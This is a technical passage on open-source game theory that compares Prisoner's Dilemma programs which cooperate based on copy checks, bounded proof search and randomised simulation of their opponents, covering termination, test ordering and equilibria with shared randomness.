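Against these opponents, the simulation test accepts everyone who cooperates, so it is the weakest possible sound test, and adding another sound test can't change M's move. The proof test is useful when the simulation takes too long, as with a DUPOC that has a large budget, or when two programs would keep simulating each other. If the simulation runs out of time and the proof test also fails, M may defect against a cooperator and get 4.

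### Cooperators that a proof search may miss

Duclaux and colleagues studied the matches among twelve programs, all with the same large proof budget, and settled 69 of the 78 pairings. The other nine, including DUPOC's match with EBot, depend on the open problem about proof length. DUPOC is involved in four of those nine. In each of the four, its opponent cooperates if DUPOC's search fails, so DUPOC alone would then miss an opponent that cooperates.

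One of the four opponents is DBot, which does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot:

```
DBot(opponent):
    if opponent cooperates with DefectBot: defect
    else: cooperate
```

DUPOC defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. As with EBot, DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove within its budget that its own search against DefectBot fails. Otherwise DUPOC gets 4 and DBot gets 0.

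M does not need the proof:

1. M's copy test fails. Its proof test may fail too, for the same reason as DUPOC's.
2. M runs DBot against M. Inside this simulation, DBot runs M against DefectBot.
3. In that inner match, all of M's tests fail, because DefectBot defects. M defects.
4. DBot sees the defection and cooperates with M. M's simulation test passes, and M cooperates.

Each player gets 3. With the extra test, M reaches mutual cooperation where DUPOC may fail to. This raises the players' total payoff from 4 to 6 but lowers the payoff to M's player from 4 to 3.

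DUPOC gets 4 against DBot only if its proof search fails, so this result isn't a strength of DUPOC. If a proof fits within the search limit, DUPOC gets 3. A designer who expected to face DUPOC would not submit DBot, because DBot may get 0 and DUPOC would get 3. If M's player knew that the opponent was DBot, the best choice would be DefectBot, which is certain to get 4. M is a sensible choice for a player who doesn't know the opponent and doesn't want to miss a cooperator.

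The same thing happens with EBot, the tournament program that bases its move on how its opponent plays against simpler programs. M defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so EBot cooperates with M, and M's simulation detects this.

CupodTrollBot shows that even a very simple behaviour can be hard to prove. Its target is CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), the mirror image of DUPOC:

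```
CupodTrollBot(opponent):
    if some proof of at most k characters shows
       "opponent's text == CUPOD's text": defect
    else: cooperate
```

CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CUPOD, so it cooperates with DUPOC. But DUPOC may be unable to prove this, because CupodTrollBot cooperates only after a search has failed. If CupodTrollBot instead compared its opponent's source code directly with CUPOD's, it would make the same moves, and DUPOC would need only a short proof. DUPOC's result can therefore depend on how the opponent's programmer implemented a trivial check.

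M's simulation test avoids this problem as long as M has enough compute to run the opponent. If CupodTrollBot has the same budget as M, simulating its search takes about as long as M's own failed proof test. As the opponent's budget grows beyond M's, simulating it soon takes too much compute. Duclaux and colleagues consider such searches impractical to run at all and establish the results by mathematical proof.

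The fourth unresolved opponent is DIMDID, which defects if it proves that its own defection would imply the opponent's. CUPOD is different, because it cooperates with DUPOC and DUPOC is certain not to prove this. Critch and colleagues had left this match as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD. In their proof system, the same swap turns every proof into another proof of equal length, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate while CUPOD defected, which is impossible because DUPOC is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever budget they share.

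M would copy CUPOD's move, so both would get 3 or both would get 1, depending on whether CUPOD finds a proof that M defects.

The table compares DUPOC with M, assuming deterministic simulations finish in time and all proof searches have the same large budget.

| Opponent | DUPOC gets | M gets | Tests by which M can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | none |
| CwC | 1 | 1 | none |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | proof, simulation |
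| DUPOC | 3 | 3 | proof, simulation |
| CIMCIC | 3 | 3 | proof, simulation |
| εGFB | 3 | 3 | proof |
| DBot | 3 or 4 | 3 | simulation, perhaps proof |
| EBot | 3 or 4 | 3 | simulation, perhaps proof |
| CupodTrollBot | 3 or 4 | 3 | simulation, perhaps proof |
| CUPOD | 4 | 1 or 3 | simulation, if CUPOD cooperates |
| DupocTrollBot | 1 | 3 | simulation, perhaps proof |

### No combination is best against every opponent

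M is certain to do better than DUPOC against only one opponent in the table, DupocTrollBot, which defects only against DUPOC's exact text. M gets 3 because its text differs from DUPOC's, which has little to do with the quality of its tests. DupocTrollBot would also cooperate with a copy of DUPOC that had an added comment or an added test that never passes.

Adding a test therefore changes both which opponents the program accepts and the program's text, and opponents may respond to that text in any way. Somebody can just as easily write a troll that defects against any program with M's text and cooperates with all others. M would get 1 against it, and CooperateBot would get 3.

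For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues use this opponent to show that no program does at least as well as all others against every opponent. This holds whatever tests X uses, because the opponent's move depends only on whether it is playing X.

Considering only modal agents, which respond to what they can prove about behaviour and ignore the text, does not avoid this problem. Barasz and colleagues report that whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example of a perverse opponent, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. M gets 1 against TrollBot, and CooperateBot gets 3.

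Proof tests also have a limit unrelated to punishment. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, numbered by K, whose cooperation depends on consistency assumptions that become harder to prove as K grows. They state, without including the proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. A program that combines several modal agents' proof tests is itself a modal agent, so if it defects against DefectBot, it has the same limit no matter how many such tests the programmer adds.

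Barasz and colleagues don't expect TrollBot to arise naturally. A troll that targets a particular text has to contain that text, or some way of recognising it, so whoever writes the troll must know the target in advance. That makes well-known programs such as DUPOC the easiest targets, and M would become one too if many players used it. M's player could escape such a troll by adding a comment to the code. The new version would then fail the copy test of every older copy of M, so the two versions would have to rely on their other tests to cooperate with each other.

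## The order of the tests and whether the program halts

The order of M's tests matters, even though M cooperates if any of them passes. In logic, "P or Q" is true whenever Q is true, but a program that evaluates P first will never get to Q if evaluating P never finishes. M's copy test and proof test always finish, since they only compare two texts and search a finite number of possible proofs, but its simulation test finishes only if the opponent's program does.

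### M against a near copy

Let M′ be M with one changed comment. Wherever M's code refers to M, the code of M′ refers to M′. Suppose that both programs simulate before they search for proofs:

1. M compares the two texts. They differ, so its copy test fails.
2. M runs M′ against M.
3. Inside this simulation, M′ compares the texts, and its copy test fails as well.
4. M′ runs M against M′. This is the match that M started with, so the same steps repeat one level down, and so on without end.

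Neither program ever gets to its proof test. If running forever counts as defection, each player gets 1.

With the proof search before the simulation, as in M's original code, the match is short:

1. M's copy test fails.
2. M searches for a proof of at most k characters that M′ cooperates with M. It finds one and cooperates.
3. M′ likewise finds a proof that M cooperates with M′, and cooperates.

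No simulation starts. To see why the proofs exist, let A be the statement "M cooperates with M′" and B the statement "M′ cooperates with M". The argument from Löb's theorem needs two implications:

> □ₖB → A
>
> □ₖA → B

Both follow from the code. If B has a proof of at most k characters, M finds it and cooperates, because the only earlier test is the copy test, which always finishes. The same is true of M′. As with two DUPOCs, "A and B" is then provable by Löb's theorem when k is large enough.

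If the simulation comes first, each program cooperates if its simulation of the other ends in cooperation, so the code yields only B → A and A → B. Both implications are true if the two programs cooperate, but also if neither does. Deriving A from □ₖB would require first deriving B from □ₖB, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. An interpreter could detect that the match repeats itself and break the loop, but the code would not determine which move to return.

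Cooper and colleagues prove that certain programs which simulate each other halt with probability 1. One of their conditions is that a program halts whenever all the simulations it starts halt. M meets this condition with its tests in either order, but that isn't enough to make it halt against M′, because every simulation in the chain waits for the next. Their result also needs a limit on the number of simulations, which depends on random numbers. Duclaux and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only sets of programs that all halt against each other.

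### Ways to make the match end

The table compares five designs, assuming that both players use the same one. A budget is "too small" if the proof search fails.

| How M and M′ run their tests | Both budgets large | Both budgets too small |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, then proof search | never halts | never halts |
| Proof search, then simulation | 3, 3 | never halts |
| Either order, with a step limit on the simulation | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
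| All tests in parallel | 3, 3 | never halts |
| Either order, with a small chance of cooperating before each simulation | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Putting the proof search first helps only if the search succeeds. If both searches fail, M and M′ then simulate each other in an endless loop.

A step limit guarantees that M halts. When the simulation runs out of steps, M treats the test as failed and moves on. The test stays sound because it passes only if the opponent has returned "cooperate". The limit should count steps rather than seconds. With a time limit, M's move could depend on how busy the computer is, so a simulation of M might not match the real run.

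A commenter on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposes a shared limit. Each program gets an allotment of steps, called "gas", and the steps used by its simulations count against that allotment, so the whole chain of simulations has to end. However, an opponent has less gas in M's simulation than in the real game. If the opponent can read how much gas it has left, it can cooperate when its gas is low and defect when its gas is full. M's simulation test would then pass, so M would cooperate and get 0.

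M can also run its tests in parallel, running one step of each in turn until one passes. Against M′, the proof search gets a third of the steps and finds its proof while the simulation is still going. Both implications needed to apply Löb's theorem hold, because M still cooperates whenever a proof of at most k characters exists. Accepting an opponent takes at most about three times as long as the quickest passing test takes alone. But M can defect only after all three tests have failed, so an opponent that never halts can keep M running forever.

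The last design uses the random stopping of εGFB, so the chain of simulations ends in cooperation even if both proof searches fail. The drawback is that M sometimes cooperates with a defector.

### When the order makes no difference

M makes the same move whatever the order of its tests if every test halts, a failed test only sends M on to the next one, and each test gives the same result wherever it comes in the order.

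*Proof.* If at least one test passes, consider the earliest passing test in a given order. All tests before it halt and fail, so M reaches it and cooperates. If no test passes, M runs through all of them and defects. Which of these two cases applies depends only on the results, and they are the same in every order. ∎

The result fails for tests that can reject an opponent outright, because M might reach the rejection before or after an acceptance.

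The assumption that results stay the same can also fail, because changing the order changes M's text and running time, and the opponent may respond to either. For example, one version of TitForTatBot runs M against CooperateBot for at most a million steps, cooperates if M cooperates within that time, and otherwise defects.

- If M simulates first, it runs CooperateBot, sees it cooperate at once, and cooperates too. The opponent therefore cooperates with M. M's simulation detects this, and each player gets 3.
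- If M searches for proofs first, it may still be searching after a million steps. There are more than 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 characters even in an alphabet of two letters. The opponent runs out of time and defects, so each player gets 1.

Simulating first is therefore better against this opponent, while searching for proofs first is better against M′. Running the tests in parallel works against both. So does running a short simulation, then a proof search, then a longer simulation. A faster proof search would also make the order matter less.

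### Unequal proof budgets

Programmers who work independently are unlikely to choose the same proof budget, but Critch proves that their programs can still cooperate. His theorem covers programs that search all proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where k is the program's proof budget, ℓ is the length of the opponent's text in characters, and G is an increasing function. Critch calls such a program "G-fair" if the proof system can show that the program cooperates if it finds a proof within this limit that its opponent cooperates. For any two G-fair programs, there is a threshold r such that they cooperate whenever both budgets are above r, however far apart the budgets are.

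The extra G(ℓ) characters are there because a proof about the opponent has to mention the opponent's budget n, and writing down n takes about log n characters. G must satisfy

> G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ),

where f grows more slowly than k but, as in the bounded version of Löb's theorem, faster than log k. With f(k) = (log₂ k)², for example, G(ℓ) must be greater than 6ℓ². For an opponent of 1,000 characters, M would have to search proofs of over six million characters, whatever its own budget.

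A G-fair program has to cooperate when it finds a proof, but it may also cooperate for other reasons. M's additional tests therefore don't stop it from being G-fair, as long as every test before the proof search halts. M only needs to add G(ℓ) to its search limit.

The theorem does not cover budgets below r, and nobody has computed r. Likewise, when Duclaux and colleagues show that a search succeeds, the result usually holds only for budgets above some unknown threshold, though their results showing that a search fails because the statement is false hold for every budget.

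Their proof hints at how large such a threshold could be. Critch expects that a proof of n characters can be checked inside the system by a proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a bound for their system that grows like the 16th power of n. This is enough for Löb's theorem, which applies the bound only to proofs whose length is a power of log k. But (log₂ k)¹⁶ is larger than k for every k from 3 up to about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, since the 16th power is only an upper bound.

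M's simulation test makes the budgets less critical. Suppose M has a large budget, but M′ has one too small for its proof search to succeed. M′ then simulates M and copies its move, so the two cooperate for the same reason that M and εGFB do. One large budget is therefore enough, although M′ must repeat M's whole search inside its simulation.

M and M′ need an even smaller proof budget if they use CIMCIC's proof test. As in M's match with CIMCIC, a short proof without Löb's theorem is then enough. It shows that if M cooperates, M′ does too, either because its proof test passes or because its simulation of M cooperates. The budget only has to be large enough for this proof and the program texts it refers to. Neither program runs its simulation in this match, but the proof depends on the simulation being in the code.

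The forum post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) describes another shortcut, an elementary proof that two DUPOC-like players cooperate with each other. The proof came from an equivalent definition of such a player. Its author found the usual proof discouraging because it needs deep mathematics to answer a simple question.

### Predicting that another search will fail

A larger budget can also be necessary to prove what an opponent does after its own search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, which is impossible in a sound system. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, but no proof of at most k characters can show that it does.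 A longer proof exists, since one can check that none of the candidates of up to k characters works.

In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded versions of their results had not yet been proved. Duclaux and colleagues have since constructed a bounded PrudentBot, but it may cooperate less than the original. Before it cooperates with DUPOC, it must prove that DUPOC's search fails against DefectBot. This leads to the same open problem about proof length as DUPOC's match with EBot. If the proof doesn't fit into a budget that both programs share, PrudentBot and DUPOC defect against each other, and so do two copies of PrudentBot.

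If PrudentBot began with a copy test, two copies of it would cooperate whatever the answer to that question. M's copy test likewise lets identical programs cooperate without a proof search, so the threshold doesn't matter for them, but it requires comparing two texts.

### Attempts to avoid nested simulation

Daniel Filan, in episode 49 of AXRP, asked Oesterheld whether two εGFBs waste time by simulating each other over and over. He liked the idea of using a proof where one exists and simulating only otherwise, which is the order in M's code. He also considered an εGFB that first checks whether the opponent's text matches its own or that of an older εGFB without this check, and cooperates if it does. Cooperating on a match is safe here because the older program either cooperates at once or copies the newer one's move. But Filan pointed out that a few added spaces in the opponent's code would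 make the match fail.

Oesterheld suggested leaving εGFB as it is and running it with a cleverer compiler. The compiler could detect that the nested calls do nothing until one of them stops. It could then draw the depth of the chain at random without running the calls, or immediately infer that the result is "cooperate". This would need only a few specific optimisations and no general proof search. It wouldn't help M and M′ if they simulate first and have no random stopping, because there is no final move for the compiler to find.

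*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to avoid nested simulation entirely. It aims to recognise "nice" opponents, which don't exploit a program they expect to cooperate. An early version ran the opponent against CooperateBot, but this test, like EBot's probes, only shows how the opponent treats another program.

The later version, NiceProbeInspector, edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of NiceProbeInspector with "cooperate". It then analyses the edited code and cooperates if that code can no longer return "defect". This works for εGFB, which cooperates on both of its branches after the edit. The edit also removes the recursion, so the analysis is easy.

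However, NiceProbeInspector defects against its own copy. Its code analyzes the opponent without simulating it, so there is no simulation to replace, and the analysis can't establish what the copy does. A copy test would fix this for identical programs but not for near copies.

A more serious problem is that NiceProbeInspector's test is unsound, because it examines an edited program instead of the actual opponent. BudgetBot, for example, simulates its opponent for one second and copies the opponent's move, but defects if time runs out. The edited BudgetBot has nothing slow left to run and always cooperates, so NiceProbeInspector cooperates with BudgetBot. In the real game, BudgetBot may run out of time while simulating NiceProbeInspector and defect, leaving NiceProbeInspector with a payoff of 0.

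CIMCIC's test also assumes that the program running it cooperates, but it leaves the opponent's code unchanged. If M used this test against BudgetBot, it would need a proof that BudgetBot cooperates if M does. When M takes so long that BudgetBot runs out of time, M can't find such a proof within its budget if the proof system is sound, so M is safe.

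## Simulation tests that use randomness

A faithful simulation of a deterministic opponent shows exactly what the opponent will do. A randomising opponent's move also depends on its random bits. M has no access to the bits the opponent will draw in the game, so it has to run the simulation on its own bits. The result is only a sample of the opponent's behaviour, and the opponent may make the other move in the game.

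### What one simulation achieves

Let c be the probability that the opponent cooperates with M, and q the probability that M cooperates with the opponent. With the payoffs used here, cooperating costs a player one point, whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation is worth three points. The average payoffs are therefore:

> opponent: 1 − c + 3q
>
> M: 1 − q + 3c

If M's copy test and proof test fail and M runs one simulation, then q = c, so both players average 1 + 2c. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, each player averages 2. In a quarter of these games, the simulation returns "cooperate" but the opponent then defects, which leaves M with 0. So the simulation test is not sound against randomising opponents, and M loses the strict safety it has against deterministic ones.

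M still gives the opponent a reason to cooperate, because the opponent's expected payoff, 1 + 2c, is highest at c = 1. The opponent may read M's code, simulate M or ignore M. Its expected payoff depends only on the resulting c, as long as it can't tell a simulation from the actual game.

### How large ε can be

Against εGFB, an unconditional defector averages 1 + 3ε. Cooperating pays 3, which gives the limit of 2/3 on ε.

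An opponent could also defect only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability c, then q = ε + (1 − ε)c, and the opponent earns

> 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

For ε below 2/3, the opponent's payoff rises with c, so any defection lowers it. At exactly 2/3, the opponent gets 3 whatever it does, and above 2/3 it does best by always defecting.

The two players can choose different values of ε. Oesterheld allows any two values from 0 to 2/3, as long as they aren't both 0. One player's ε can be 0 because the chain of simulations ends as soon as either program stops simulating.

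With other payoffs, we also have to check opponents that defect only some of the time. Suppose that defecting alone pays 5 instead of 4. An unconditional defector then earns 1 + 4ε, and ruling it out gives a limit of 1/2 on ε. At ε = 0.4, an unconditional defector gets only 2.6, but an opponent that defects one time in six averages about 3.02. Ruling out such partial defectors as well lowers the limit to 1/3.

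### Accepting on either of two simulations

Now suppose that a program runs two simulations, each with fresh random bits, and cooperates if either returns "cooperate". It defects only if both simulations return "defect", so q = 1 − (1 − c)² and the opponent earns

> 1 + 5c − 3c².

The opponent's average payoff is 3 if it always cooperates (c = 1), but it peaks at about 3.08 if the opponent defects one time in six (c = 5/6). The program still cooperates with the defecting opponent 35 times out of 36 and averages only 2.53.

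Either simulation on its own would have made certain cooperation the opponent's best choice. Accepting on either one removes that incentive, so no equilibrium is left in which both players always cooperate. More simulations make matters worse:

| Number of simulations | Opponent's best c | Opponent's average | Program's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.22 | 2.04 |
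| 5 | 0.49 | 3.41 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 3.62 | 0.97 |

With ten simulations, the program does slightly worse than it would under mutual defection, although it has examined its opponent ten times.

The same happens in every Prisoner's Dilemma and for every number of simulations n ≥ 2. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, and S the payoff for cooperating alone, and let the opponent defect with probability d.

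*Proof.* The program defects only if all n simulations return "defect", which has probability dⁿ. If the program always cooperated, the opponent would gain d(T − R) over R. The program's defections cost the opponent at most dⁿ(T − S), because no two payoffs in the game differ by more than T − S. The opponent therefore comes out ahead whenever

> dⁿ⁻¹ < (T − R)/(T − S).

The right-hand side is positive, so for n ≥ 2 a small enough d always satisfies the condition. ∎

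With two simulations, an opponent that defects 1% of the time gains from defecting in 1% of games but loses the program's cooperation in only 0.01% of them, compared with 1% if the program runs one simulation. For the payoffs used here, a small drop in the opponent's probability of cooperating, c, must lower the program's probability of cooperating, q, by at least a third as much, or the opponent gains by defecting occasionally.

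The program can therefore run a second simulation with some probability s after the first fails. Near c = 1, a drop in c then lowers q by 1 − s times that amount, so cooperating with certainty remains the opponent's best choice as long as s ≤ 2/3.

Estimating c from many simulations doesn't help if the program then accepts any estimate above a threshold. If the threshold is 90%, an opponent that cooperates slightly more often than that gets nearly 3.1.

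### Why the proof test does no harm

M also accepts if any of several tests passes, but only one of them relies on a sample. Its proof test requires a proof that the opponent cooperates whatever random bits it draws. If the opponent defects with any positive probability, no sound proof system can prove this, because it is false. The copy test fails too, because copies of M always cooperate with M. M can then accept only through its single simulation, so the opponent earns 1 + 2c, which is less than 3.

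An opponent that is certain to cooperate gets 3 whether it passes the proof test or the simulation test. The program can therefore use the proof test to cooperate with opponents that are too slow to simulate, without rewarding occasional defection. The same holds for any number of further tests, as long as each passes only opponents that are certain to cooperate.

A weaker proof test would lose this property. Suppose M accepted a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least 95%. An opponent that cooperates exactly 95% of the time would pass every time and earn 3.05. In general, a threshold of θ lets the opponent earn 4 − θ, so any threshold below 1 breaks the equilibrium, even if M has no other test. The relaxed PrudentBot avoids this problem because its threshold applies only to how the opponent treats DefectBot.

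How harshly a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time is less clear. On AXRP, Oesterheld raised this case and thought the answer probably depended on the game. The rules above give very different results:

| Rule | Opponent's average | Program's average |
|---|---|---|
| Proof test only | 0.05 | 3.85 |
| One simulation | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Either of two simulations | 3.04 | 2.85 |
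| Both of two simulations | 2.76 | 2.95 |

DUPOC, which relies only on proof, always defects against this opponent and gains a lot by doing so. M's simulation lets it respond in proportion to the opponent's occasional defection. The opponent scores a tenth of a point less than it would under full cooperation, so defecting occasionally is unprofitable.

### Reusing the same random bits

A programmer may have good reasons to run more than one simulation. For example, running a short simulation before the proof search and a longer one after it helps against opponents with time limits. But if each simulation draws fresh random bits, a fast opponent gets two chances to pass. The same happens if M reruns a failed test.

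M can avoid this by drawing one random string and using it in all its simulations of the opponent. If the short simulation finishes with "defect", the long one then returns "defect" too. M accepts only if the opponent cooperates on that string, so q is at most c however many simulations M runs. For an opponent that always finishes in time, the payoff is again 1 + 2c. The players don't need to share randomness, since M only reuses its own.

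M must control every source of randomness the simulated program can reach. If the opponent can read the system clock or call its own random number generator, it can behave differently in each simulation, and M again accepts if either of two samples passes. Running the opponent on two different parts of the same string also gives it two chances to pass.

### Requiring both simulations to pass

A program can also treat the two simulations the opposite way and cooperate only if both return "cooperate". Then q = c², and the opponent earns

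> 1 − c + 3c².

This is 1 at c = 0, 3 at c = 1, and lower than 3 in between. An opponent that defects slightly loses more under this rule than under a single simulation. If it defects 1% of the time, it loses about 0.05 points instead of 0.02.

The extra deterrence isn't necessary in this Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be in other games. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a trust game in which Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2. Sending it doubles the money, and Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4.

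If Player 1 simulates Player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair, a Player 2 who is fair with probability f earns f(6 − 4f) on average. This peaks at $2.25 when f = 3/4, so Player 2 does better by being greedy a quarter of the time than by always being fair, which earns $2. If Player 1 requires two fair simulations, Player 2 earns f²(6 − 4f) on average, which is highest at f = 1, so Player 1 can safely send the money and gets $4.

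This works because Player 2's program simply returns "fair" and never simulates Player 1's. On AXRP, Oesterheld pointed out that a player who is the only one simulating could run 10,000 simulations. When both programs simulate, the simulations multiply. The following program adds εGFB's random stopping to the rule:

```
BothSim(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    run opponent against BothSim twice, with fresh random bits
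    if both runs return "cooperate": cooperate
    else: defect
```

When BothSim plays its own copy, every run that doesn't stop at once starts two more, and each of those may start two more in turn. Let h be the probability that a run eventually halts. It halts if it stops at once or if both of its simulations halt, so

> h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε), and the halting probability is the smaller one. BothSim therefore halts with certainty only if ε ≥ 1/2. At ε = 0.1 it halts about 11% of the time, and at ε = 0.01 about 1%. Cooper and colleagues derive the same bound for programs that simulate two opponents, because the calls multiply in the same way.

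A program that cooperates when either simulation passes avoids this problem if it runs the simulations one after the other. When two copies of a program with random stopping play each other, the first simulation always ends in cooperation, so the second never starts.

A defector earns 1 + 3ε against BothSim, just as against εGFB, so ε can't be too large. Opponents that defect only sometimes do no better than the better of always cooperating and always defecting, because the opponent's payoff is convex in c. The upper limit on ε is therefore again 2/3, which leaves a range for ε from 1/2 to 2/3.

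The number of program calls also depends on ε. If N is the average number, counting the original run, then N = 1 + 2(1 − ε)N, so

> N = 1/(2ε − 1).

At ε = 0.6 a run needs 5 calls on average, and at ε = 0.51 it needs 50. At ε = 1/2 it still halts with probability 1, but the average number of calls is infinite.

Even in this range, BothSim is a poor choice. At ε = 0.6 it cooperates with DefectBot 60% of the time and gets 0.4 on average, while DefectBot gets 2.8. An εGFB with ε = 0.01 would get 0.99 against DefectBot. Filan said on AXRP that a program with ε above one half is hardly simulating.

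### Simulations that stop together

Cooper and colleagues found a way to run several simulations with a small ε. Their programs receive a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and look for the first number below ε. The count of numbers before it is the program's "time step", as if the program were simulating a repeated game.

If ε = 0.1 and the sequence starts 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the first number below 0.1 comes after two others, so the program is on step 2. It simulates the players' programs on the sequence with the first number removed, which puts them on step 1, and with the first two removed, which puts them on step 0. A program on step 0 acts immediately. Every simulation is on an earlier step than the program that started it, so the process ends with probability 1 for any positive ε.

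The average running time is still infinite when at least two programs have an ε below 1/2. Most of the simulations are exact repeats, however, so if the programs store each result and reuse it, the average becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

A program built this way can observe a whole history of simulated moves and defect if the opponent defected at any step. This applies the rule that all simulations must pass, now with a small ε and guaranteed halting. But the simulations are no longer independent, because they all run on parts of the same sequence. Cooper and colleagues show how an opponent can exploit this. The opponent bases its decision on the number that follows the first one below ε, which is the same in every simulation, however many numbers the program has removed from the front. The opponent then defects in all simulations or in none, so running many simulations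 detects it no more often than running one.

Reusing random numbers therefore fixes a program that accepts if any simulation passes, because the opponent no longer gets several chances to pass, but it weakens a program that requires every simulation to pass, which now has only one chance to catch the opponent.

The detection rate of one simulation is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, but not in the trust game, where Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can't sustain the fair outcome when each uses its own random sequence. The researchers sketch a more general program that takes several independent samples but restricts them all to earlier steps so that it still halts. They conjecture, but haven't proved, which equilibria such programs could reach.

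### When the players share randomness

All players may also share the same random sequence, for example from a public source. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation is then as powerful as comparing program texts, apart from borderline cases. Their programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could force them down to. Such results are called folk theorems.

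Without shared randomness, they prove a folk theorem only for games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since a player always loses one point by cooperating and always gains three when the other cooperates. The two players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation without shared randomness.

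Players need shared randomness when several of them have to punish a defector together. Cooper and colleagues use a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the other two with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

With a shared sequence, the pirates can sustain 10 each, because the other two both see the same simulated defection and hire lawyers together. Without it, pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4. The other two then each detect a defection with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 actually does. They both hire lawyers with probability only 9/16, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

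Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that use their opponents' code only to run simulations and don't punish by running forever can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates. It is still unknown exactly which equilibria such programs can reach.

Even with a shared sequence, a simulation doesn't show the opponent's actual move, because it runs on a shortened version of the sequence. If the opponent uses only the shared numbers and doesn't simulate M, M can simulate the opponent on the full sequence, so the simulated move is the real one and the test is sound again. If both programs did this to each other, neither would get to an earlier step, and they would simulate each other forever.

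Opponents can also avoid the shared sequence by using private random numbers. Cooper and colleagues therefore have their programs check whether a simulated program reads its private numbers, and punish it if it does. No algorithm can decide in general whether the private numbers affect the program's move, so the check flags any access. An εGFB that tosses a private coin would be punished along with real defectors. When Filan questioned this rule on AXRP, Oesterheld agreed that the scheme might need to be more tolerant and said private randomness is harmless in some games.

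The players also have to agree on which public source to use and how to read it. If they use different sources, they have no shared randomness. If they use the same source but choose different values of ε, their programs still halt, but their match no longer corresponds exactly to a repeated game.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that players could do without a public source of randomness by each putting a random seed in their program. The programs would combine the seeds and generate a common sequence from the result. As long as one player picks a seed uniformly at random, the others can't influence the combined seed. But a finite seed produces only finitely many sequences, so there is a latest possible time step. A program that detected it was on that step could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. They hope that long seeds would make this impractical to exploit, but leave the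 question to future work.

If two players submit M with different random seeds, their programs have different texts, so the copy test fails unless M ignores the seed when it compares the texts.

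## When one test accepts and another rejects

M cooperates as soon as one test passes, whatever the other tests return. This is harmless if the other tests merely fail to pass, but less obviously right if one of them has found a reason to defect or has run out of time.

### Failed tests, reasons to defect and timeouts

In most disagreements, a program passes one test and fails another. For example, DBot may pass M's simulation test but fail its proof test. M can ignore the failure, because finding no proof within its budget is not evidence that DBot defects.

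A reason to defect is a positive finding, such as a proof that the opponent would cooperate even with DefectBot. If M's tests are sound and one has passed, no other test can find that the opponent defects against M, because the passed test rules that out. If M finds a proof that a deterministic opponent cooperates and a simulation of the same match returns "defect", one of the two tests is faulty. M's programmer could let the simulation's "defect" override the proof. This rule never changes M's move when both tests are sound, and it can prevent a payoff of 0 if the proof checker has a bug.

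However, M must then run the simulation even after finding a proof, so M and its near copy M′ are back in their endless loop. A step limit ends the loop but leaves M with a proof and an unfinished simulation. M can treat the timeout in two ways:

- **As no verdict.** The proof decides, and M and M′ cooperate if their proof budgets are large enough and the step limit is shorter than a full proof search.
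- **As a rejection.** M and M′ both defect. Neither simulation can finish within its limit, because it contains another simulation with the same limit.

Treating a timeout as a rejection doesn't make M safer if its tests are sound, and it prevents M from cooperating with any opponent on which even one test times out. Treating a timeout as a pass is worse, since M would cooperate without evidence. CUPOD does this when its proof search runs out of budget. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CUPOD with a budget of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot because even the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

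The programmer therefore needs a priority rule only for a reason to defect, to settle whether it outranks a passed test. For a timeout, the programmer only has to decide whether it counts as a verdict.

### An unconditional cooperator

CooperateBot is the simplest opponent that gives M a reason to defect. DUPOC proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates too and gets 3. PrudentBot finds the same proof, but to cooperate it also needs a proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. No such proof exists, so PrudentBot defects and gets 4.

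Barasz and colleagues consider DUPOC's cooperation here a waste. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, and say that nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. They add that this would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

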